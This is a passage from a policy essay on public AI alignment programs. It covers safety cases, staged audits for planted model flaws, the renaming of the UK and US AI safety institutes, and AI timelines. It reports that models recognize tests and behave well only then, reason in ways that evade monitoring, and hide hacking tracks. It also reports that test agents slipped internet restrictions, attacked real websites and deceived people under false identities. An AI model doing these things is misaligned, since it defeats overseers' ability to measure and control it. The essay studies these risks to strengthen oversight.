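All these measures become less reliable if a model can tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 conversations came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that in about 13 percent of conversations with an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test.

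Models have become much more capable since then and are probably better at this. Counting how often they mention a test is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model could therefore recognize a test and leave no written sign of it.

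Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 percent of real conversations, but recognizes 80 percent of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.8 percent. If the next version recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2 percent. The developer will report a fourfold improvement, although the model still misbehaves in 4 percent of real conversations.

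Researchers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations or, if they have the model's weights, by suppressing its recognition of tests. A program should also report its test scores with an estimate of how many tests the model recognized. OpenAI has proposed tracking whether a model recognizes tests during its own training and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

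### The safety case as a measure of success

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Anthropic has published sketches of what a safety case for AI might look like. It thinks real-world safety probably can't be guaranteed mathematically and would aim instead for an argument that others can check, ideally with an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe. A complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

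*Safety Cases* (2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- **Inability:** the system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- **Control:** it might be capable, but isolation, monitoring and other barriers would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but will not try to.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge that the system is safe.

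These categories suggest measuring an alignment program's success by how much of a developer's safety argument rests on trustworthiness. Companies lose the argument from inability as their models improve, and OpenAI now depends heavily on control while it trains models. The program will have achieved something important when a developer can remove some of those controls and still persuade a skeptical reviewer that the system is safe.

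*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what an argument from trustworthiness would have to establish. It describes an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate with another AI system. The argument depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay about as honest after release, and its users can tolerate some errors. If each claim had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 percent. Writing out the claims would help a program decide which one most needs research.

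OpenAI has started to use safety cases as a condition for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

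Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the training team's argument, and the team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings.

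The dissenting report is the best of these ideas, because a team that writes its own safety case will tend to look for evidence that lets it continue. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes would all work for OpenAI. The guidelines also don't cover how the model is used later. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

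One reason for that doubt, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is that researchers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems. The paper adds that developers and regulators need enough capable people to review the arguments. A public program could train those reviewers and pay them to try to prove a company's case wrong.

### Five stages, each with a reason to stop

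A program could combine blind tests and safety cases in stages, as in the following draft. The numbers are starting points for negotiation. Most importantly, the founders should agree on them before anyone sees the results.

| Stage | Milestone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Outsiders hide 100 flaws in medium-sized models and add 100 normal models. Auditors find at least 80 flaws and wrongly accuse no more than 5 normal models. | If auditors who can see inside the models do no better after two years than people who only question them, stop expanding that work and fund new ideas. |
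| Transfer | The same methods find at least 70 percent of flaws in models ten times larger, including flaws that arose by accident. | If they find fewer than half, do not pay for experiments on frontier models. |
| Repair | Researchers remove the flaws. Other auditors, using techniques the repairers never saw, find no more than 10 percent of them still there. | If more than 10 percent remain, withdraw the method, because it may have taught models to hide flaws. |
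| Predict | Before a frontier model's release, researchers record which failures it will have, and do better than ordinary testers. | If they fail for three releases in a row, cut spending on frontier experiments. |
| Rely | A developer's safety case for a stated use rests mainly on alignment, and independent reviewers cannot break it. | If reviewers break it, restore the isolation and monitoring. If no developer has tried within three years, stop expanding the program. |

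The first stage needs many models because small tests produce imprecise estimates. If auditors find 16 of 20 flaws, their true success rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If they find 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 percent.

Even a method that passed would raise many false alarms in practice. If one in 100 commercial models had a dangerous hidden objective, 1,000 models would include 10 dangerous ones. A method that just met the first milestone would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 other models. Only about one in seven flagged models would be dangerous, so developers would need a second, independent test before they scrapped a model.

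Reaching the last stage would not prove that the methods work on every future system, so reviewers should approve a safety case only up to a stated level of capability and require a new one above it. OpenAI's leaders have suggested a similar arrangement, in which companies would prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, they would ask mainly whether people can still monitor the model. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

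### What should follow from a negative result

When an approach fails, the program should publish what the team tried, move the money elsewhere and offer the researchers other work. Otherwise the researchers will have good reason to ask for another year to continue the failed approach.

Evidence that alignment itself is too hard for now would require several rival methods to fail in a similar way as models grew. For instance, every method might find about 85 percent of planted flaws in small models, 65 percent in models ten times larger and 40 percent in models 100 times larger. This would be one of a program's most valuable findings, because it would show roughly how large models could get before developers could no longer trust their methods.

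After such a finding, developers should not train models beyond the largest size at which the evidence still supported a safety case. The research program would naturally ask for a bigger budget, and some extra money for new ideas might be sensible. The government should also move money from the failing methods to containment and to ways of checking that other countries are observing the same limit. The limit should last until a new method passes the blind tests at the next size. An outside team should repeat the tests at least once a year, in case the first result was wrong.

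OpenAI's 2023 announcement was vague about what would happen if the team failed to reach a very high level of confidence. OpenAI hoped that the findings would still let the company and others "plan appropriately." It has since shown that a company can stop for a while. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got around its internet restrictions in September.

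These pauses were voluntary, and a company can also drop a promise to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. If a government wanted a negative result to have consequences, it would have to write them into law before the research began, when nobody knew which companies they would hurt.

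## Would a government safety body keep to its purpose?

Writing the consequences into law would achieve little if the agency running the program had turned to other work before the results came in. Mission drift occurs when an organization's original purpose is gradually replaced by another. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 and removed "safety" from its name in 2025. Both institutes mainly tested companies' models, so neither was an alignment program, but few public bodies have come as close to being one.

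### Britain: from safety to security

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the time of his AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Eastern Eye, critics thought it might slow innovation or duplicate work companies were already doing. Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024, but the new Labour government kept the institute.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Ministers dropped subjects that matter to the public but have little to do with whether people can control a powerful AI system, and they kept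 alignment. Five months later the institute opened the Alignment Project, and it still lists "safeguards, alignment, and control" as part of its mission.

The institute's security tests have also produced evidence about alignment. In July 2026 researchers gave AI models unrestricted internet access and hacking exercises against simulated targets. Eastern Eye reported that in 10 of 122 tests, the model attacked a real website instead. One model wrote malicious software, contacted software owners under false identities and tried to persuade them to install it. Another switched to Danish after working out a system administrator's nationality. The institute said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

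The institute halted some of its testing, admitted that it should not have allowed unrestricted access without closer supervision, and reported the incident to two other government bodies. The lapse in supervision was a serious mistake for a safety body, but an institute that cared only about its reputation or about pleasing the companies would have had good reason to keep it quiet.

The alignment grants are a less encouraging sign. The Alignment Project's second round did not open, yet in October the government promised the institute more money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes ministers justifying the wider package by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming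 language. Officials who receive money after a hacking scare will probably spend it on hacking risks first. The British institute still works on alignment, but its alignment grants have not kept pace with its budget.

### The United States: three names in three years

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. It worked with more than 200 universities, companies and other organizations. In April 2024 the department named as the institute's head of AI safety Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback at OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. The institute and its British counterpart also jointly tested at least one model before its release.

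The institute's agenda had started to narrow before Christiano arrived. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro 2025) describes a November 2023 workshop where NIST proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", which it later turned into a group on safety and security. Oduro wanted the institute to pay more attention to discrimination, and sees the change as an early warning of what followed.

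President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired then reported that the AI Safety Institute's staff had been told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they evaluated. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that he wanted it to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

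The word "demonstrable" excludes much of alignment. Researchers can demonstrate that a model helps a chemist make a poison, but they cannot yet demonstrate how an AI far more capable than people would behave. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the center, none of which was alignment: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

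The center then lost two directors in three months. The first, Collin Burns, had led the study in which a model like GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. The White House asked him to resign in April 2026, days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realized he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The center still had no permanent director in November.

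By October the administration had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists testing "demonstrable risks" and opposing foreign regulation among the center's tasks, so its work seems to have changed less than its name.

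### Did the American center stop publishing?

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government test advanced models. The next week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the government's AI-testing center to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect (carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). In May, the White House had also made the center take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

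The Associated Press made too broad a claim in November when it wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). On July 17 the center released an assessment of GLM-5.2, which NIST (2026) found potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. Six days later, NIST released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study of another Chinese model conducted jointly with the British institute. The center has also issued guidance, under its newest name, on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI.

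FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a further publication, DualChem, which came out in October. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, developed it with the center and used it to test about 30 frontier models. On average, the models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

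DualChem shows that the center was still doing research that others could publish. But Scale released the benchmark and the results, so DualChem does not show that officials had let the center publish its own assessments again. The two July assessments are stronger evidence against a complete halt, and they fit a pattern of publishing assessments of Chinese developers' models. After the first renaming, the center also published evaluations of DeepSeek's models and of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

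More accurately, the center kept publishing on Chinese models at least until late July 2026, while the public learned little from it about the safety of American ones. In late November its website still listed the assessment of GLM-5.2 under its latest news. The center helps American companies sell their models when it finds that a Chinese model is weak, but it hurts one of those companies when it finds that an American model deceives its users.

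Meanwhile, the White House was taking closer control of the center. In October, CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to La Nación. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to produce key documents about the framework, although it had reached an agreement with the nonprofit that sued for them.

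### Where the pressure comes from

Both institutes are part of government departments, so a minister could change their purpose with an announcement. The American institute is in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Opposing foreign regulation fits that aim better than research that might delay an American product. The British institute is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has more reason to value research but also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. An alignment program at either institute would depend on officials who have other goals for its budget.

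Security agencies add a different pressure because they need to know, before a new model is released, whether it can break into a power station. According to Hindustan Times, some American officials thought the June order assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo issued around the same time mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting decisions about model safety as matters of executive discretion and secrecy. If results are secret, a security agency can still act on them, but alignment researchers elsewhere can't use them.

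Companies have influence because they decide what the testers see. The American center relies on voluntary agreements, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the government renegotiated the older ones to fit Lutnick's directives. The British institute has also relied on companies' consent, and in 2026 it temporarily lost access to some unreleased models. Critics quoted in La Nación fear that officials could alter or mute the American center's findings to please the industry, but they offer no example of an altered finding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and responsibility. Support from companies can protect a testing body from the White House, but it also gives the body another reason not to offend them.

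Elections only partly explain the changes to these bodies. The British institute survived a change of governing party and then a change of prime minister. In the United States, Trump's taking office led to the first renaming, but the dismissal of Burns, the publishing halt and the move toward the White House all came more than a year into the same presidency. The more immediate causes of these later changes were powerful new models and a dispute among officials over who should test them.

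A safety institute can also drift from its purpose without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, and testing each new model takes ten of them two months. If companies release 12 models a year, testing uses the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers and leaves 80 for slower work such as alignment research. If companies release 40 models a year, testing uses about 67 and leaves 33. The institute's leaders never decided to cut alignment research, but it shrinks because they assign staff first to testing, which, unlike alignment research, has deadlines.

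Managers also find measurable work easier to defend than slow theory. In Wentworth's example, Bob's small demonstrations won him another grant. When Scale asked which national security subject to start with, the government chose chemistry, where a team can write questions, have experts check them and report a score within a budget cycle.

### Does a security label protect safety research?

Some supporters of these institutes would call the changes a worthwhile trade-off. Politicians who distrust AI safety will still fund work to stop hackers and terrorists, so a security label keeps the researchers employed. Much of the work is also the same. Studying how to stop an agent from hacking real companies teaches an institute something about alignment, whether or not a criminal directed the agent.

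Britain's experience supports much of this argument. After it was renamed, the institute kept alignment in its mission, gained a fund for alignment research and received more money. Its hacking exercises revealed deception that nobody had asked for. Although ministers had told it to concentrate on security, the institute also kept some of its work on AI's effects on society and featured a large study, published in *Science*, of how chatbots persuade people.

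The American record gives the argument much less support. The center had a very small budget under its new label, which also attracted security officials who wanted to take over its work. Some of its research is still useful for alignment because it examines how models behave. The center has studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 measured how easily outsiders could hijack the model's actions. But much of its published work compares the capabilities of American and Chinese models, which mainly shows who is ahead.

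Nobody can know what would have happened without the new names. The Trump administration might have closed a body called the AI Safety Institute altogether, in which case even a diminished center is an improvement. Money probably explains part of the difference too, since the British institute is much better funded and can meet urgent requests while still paying for some research that takes years. Renaming seems to help where a government already wants the research and has money for it, but it did not create that support in Washington.

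### What could hold a program to its purpose?

No law establishes the American center, and some members of Congress want to pass one. On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on technical experts. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to vote each year to provide the authorized money.

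Such a law would make the center harder to abolish, but officials might still choose a compliant director or ask the staff to stay quiet unless Congress also wrote rules on appointments and publication. A law can also move the work elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in November, that would require developers to give their models to the National Security Agency before release, for reviews of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Access would no longer be voluntary, but the models would go to a secretive intelligence agency, and alignment researchers would not benefit directly.

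The midterm elections changed the chances of legislation by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Five Democratic senators had already written in August that predictable evaluation of frontier models needed a basis in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. But the cooperation behind Obernolte's bill may be weakening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked with him on a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him. A law that only one party supports would be easier for the other to repeal.

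ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI program, is a stronger model. The 2022 act that created ARIA bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years, a protection the AI Security Institute lacks.

Multi-year funding would give a government fewer chances to interfere. If each annual budget carries a 15 percent chance of a deep cut, a program has a 56 percent chance of suffering at least one in five years. A single five-year commitment would expose it to one such decision instead of five. The program would have to receive the money up front, because a government can revise a spending plan. Even then, ministers could spend the money on something else.

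An independent board could guard the purpose more directly. Its members would need long, overlapping terms and the power to appoint the director and publish findings without a minister's approval. An advisory board could only have complained when the White House removed Burns. Some members would need to come from outside the AI companies and security agencies, or the board could bring the same pressures into the program. In the United States, the board's independence would also depend on how freely the president could dismiss its members.

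An international charter is the hardest of these protections for one government to undo. CERN's convention, signed in 1953, states that the laboratory shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to make its results generally available. A similar charter for alignment research would address both secrecy and capture by security agencies. With such a charter, though, the program could lose its most reliable political support, since governments have paid for AI safety largely because they fear attacks. A government that disliked the results could also still withhold its money or its companies' models.

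A separate alignment budget is simpler, and it would stop a surge in testing from pulling researchers away, provided that an outside panel decided what counted as alignment. Otherwise managers could spend the money on testing by labeling the tests as alignment. The European plan's guaranteed share for foundational research would face the same problem. Giving the money to a different organization would be safer still, because the people who test new models would never have to choose between meeting a deadline and working on a ten-year problem. The two organizations could share models and computing.

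The table applies the five safeguards to things that have already happened to the two institutes.

| Event | Statute | Multi-year money | Independent board | International charter | Separate alignment budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers rename the body and narrow its work | Helps if it states the purpose | No help | Helps if ministers need its consent | Helps | Protects only alignment |
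| The White House removes a new director | Helps if it limits dismissals | No help | Helps if the board appoints the director | Helps | No help |
| Officials halt public assessments | Helps if it requires publication | No help | Helps if the board controls publication | Helps if it requires publication | No help |
| An alignment fund does not reopen | Helps if it requires regular rounds | Helps if the money is only for alignment | May help | May help | Helps most |

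A national program could get most of this protection from a statute that named alignment as the purpose, required publication by default, created the board and set up the separate budget. A charter would add more protection, but governments would take longer to agree on it.

The law should fix the body's purpose but let it change its methods. When ARIA turned toward cybersecurity, which could look like drift, it publicly explained its technical reasons. The board could allow similar changes if the director published the reasons first and outside alignment researchers had time to object.

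## Could the program deliver before it was needed?

A statute, an independent board and a separate budget would help protect an alignment program, but they take time to set up. Some forecasters now expect AI companies to automate their own research within about a year. If they are right, a program set up this way could produce its first results too late.

### How long such bodies take to start

CERN took almost eight years to get from a proposal to its first experiments. In December 1949 a French official read out a statement by the physicist Louis de Broglie calling for a multinational laboratory. According to Seifert's informal history of the founding, the American physicist Isidor Rabi took a resolution to UNESCO in June 1950, and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi then toured Europe to win over governments and academics. Eleven countries signed a first agreement in 1952, and a convention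 followed in 1953. Seifert puts the time from de Broglie's statement to full ratification at almost four and a half years, but it was closer to five, because the convention took effect only in September 1954. The first accelerator started up in 1957.

Diplomacy took longer than construction. The British questioned the cost, and Niels Bohr, who had his own plans, doubted that the project was feasible.

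UK AISI started much faster. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, who had proposed his sealed "Island" the same month, became its chair in June and had researchers at work by September. The taskforce became the institute in November and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. It needed no treaty or new buildings, and companies had already trained the models it tested.

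### How long there may be

The fastest forecasts rely heavily on one investigation. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

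The report's main published evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident.

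Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers well-specified tasks, and much of alignment research is not well specified. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the newest internal model said on average that it made them 12 times as productive. Yet progress only doubled. If those estimates were accurate, AI would be speeding up a little over half of the work and leaving the rest at its old pace.

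Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. The forecast assumes that METR is right and that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors.

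Their dates have moved a good deal this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On September 30, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, and six weeks later he thought 2027 was likely.

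In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google shows agents handling much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between this data and the forecasts is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The agents succeed 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

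These figures are a good reason to doubt full automation in 2027, but a weak reason to think it is decades away. The success rate on the shorter tasks was 23 percent in March, so it doubled in seven months. The figures are also compatible with METR's estimate, since METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone.

In surveys, AI researchers have given much later dates for general AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers, surveyed in late 2023, gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060, so these slower forecasts have moved earlier too.

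| Forecaster | Event | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team | 2027 | METR is right, and nobody slows down much |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 | Anthropic's internal measure keeps rising at its recent rate |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | None stated; this is a company target |
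| Naam | Agents working alone stay well behind the fast forecasts | No date | Real tasks are a better guide than benchmarks |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50 percent by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which makes this question harder for evaluators to answer.

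### From a budget to a first result

A program has to get funding, hire people, obtain computing power and then run experiments. The schedule below is for an American program that Congress takes up in January 2027. It assumes that the program, once funded, takes as long to hire people and produce its first results as UK AISI did after it was announced. It also assumes that renting computers takes six months and building a data center takes two years.

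| Step | Emergency spending bill | Regular annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Congress provides the money | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| First researchers start | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Rented computing is available | October 2027 | July 2028 |
| First results | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| The program's own data center opens | April 2029 | January 2030 |

Even the emergency program would have produced no results by the time AI took over the research if Lifland and colleagues are right, but it would have about 19 years if the surveyed researchers are right. An international laboratory that moved at CERN's pace would run its first experiments in 2034, which is far too late on Lifland and colleagues' forecast but 13 years early on the surveyed researchers' forecast. ITER's delays suggest that such a laboratory could take longer than CERN did.

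First results would also come long before a method that companies trust. The program could help soonest by buying more computing for existing research teams, since this would avoid most of the hiring. Resolution got its grant six weeks after first speaking to its donor.

The program could be worth funding even if it would probably arrive late. By the earlier calculation, a $24 billion program would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of everyone in the United States dying by 1 in 140,000. If it had a one-in-four chance of meeting the deadline, it would have to cut the risk by 1 in 35,000 if it was ready in time. The fast forecast is therefore a stronger reason to avoid slow designs than to avoid spending the money.

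### Start now and let AI catch up

People who want to start at once hope that automation will let the program deliver in time. The AI systems that shorten the time available could also do alignment research, and agents have already beaten human researchers on problems with a clear score. A program that had good tests and plenty of computing power ready in 2027 could use better agents as soon as they appeared.

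*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a forum post, gives a reason not to wait for a crisis. In its scenario, leading scientists recognize the danger only a few months or years before AGI, and a government then gives them tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the post, even 40 excellent, well-funded scientists probably could not solve alignment in a few years from today's starting point, because conceptual work is hard to do in parallel and they would lack a roadmap, which earlier research would provide.

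A reader of the post observed that even the Manhattan Project was late by one standard. Physicists had wanted the bomb before the war in Europe ended, and Germany surrendered two months before the first test. Better centrifuges for separating uranium might have saved a year, but nobody could have known that at the time. Another reader replied that the real aim was to get the bomb before the Axis powers did, which the project achieved.

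Those who favor a slowdown object that people may not be able to check what automated researchers produce. Besides the problems of models recognizing tests and reasoning without writing it down, Kokotajlo (2026) warns in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that models are becoming good enough at hacking to cover their tracks. People also have less time to check, since Anthropic finished training at least one new internal model, and probably two, before METR's 11-week investigation ended.

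This objection is a strong reason not to rely on automation alone, especially as so much alignment work is hard to score, but a much weaker reason to delay starting. Tests, model libraries and trained reviewers would be useful however fast AI develops.

### Slow AI down while the research is done

On September 12, 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it.

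Kokotajlo made a more specific proposal to the Senate. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to about 10 percent. The rest could go to customers and safety research.

Cutting developers' research computing to a fifth could delay AI progress substantially. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that developers must quadruple their research computing to double the pace of progress. On that assumption, the cut would reduce the pace to about 45 percent of what it was. If the cut began in January 2027 and every leading developer made it, a milestone otherwise due at the end of that year would slip to about March 2029. The emergency program would then have its first results ten months before the milestone instead of five months after it. If safety research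 now gets 5 percent of computing power, as the paper also assumes, an eighth of the computing power freed by the cut would be enough to double that amount.

Supporters of research can fairly reply that a pause with no research program behind it would end with the same unsolved problems. Supporters of enforcement distrust competing companies' promises. METR's findings give them some support, because Anthropic was moving at about twice its old pace while its chief executive asked for restraint. But most of METR's data comes from before Amodei's essay, so it can't show that anyone broke a promise. Kokotajlo suggests judging the companies by whether their progress toward automated research visibly slows. To do that, outsiders would need to see much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

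ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions by writing that publishing the causes of the speedup could hand others "a roadmap". Any developers left out of a slowdown would have time to catch up even without such a roadmap.

### Put enforcement first

Some advocates of international regulation consider a "CERN for AI" a distraction. They believe that governments already know enough to forbid the most dangerous development and lack only the will. In their view, the new public laboratory that politicians like would trail the companies by several generations and leave the companies' incentives unchanged. They want governments to agree on red lines first and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects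 nuclear sites.

The argument about incentives is hard to answer because a better alignment method protects nobody if the least careful developer ignores it, and funding research cannot make that developer adopt it.

Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without understanding alignment, so they could enforce a limit on the size of training runs quite soon. But a rule that allowed large models only if they were safe would need reliable safety tests, and finding those tests is one of the program's main jobs. Without them, a government would have to keep the limit indefinitely or lift it without knowing whether larger models were safe.

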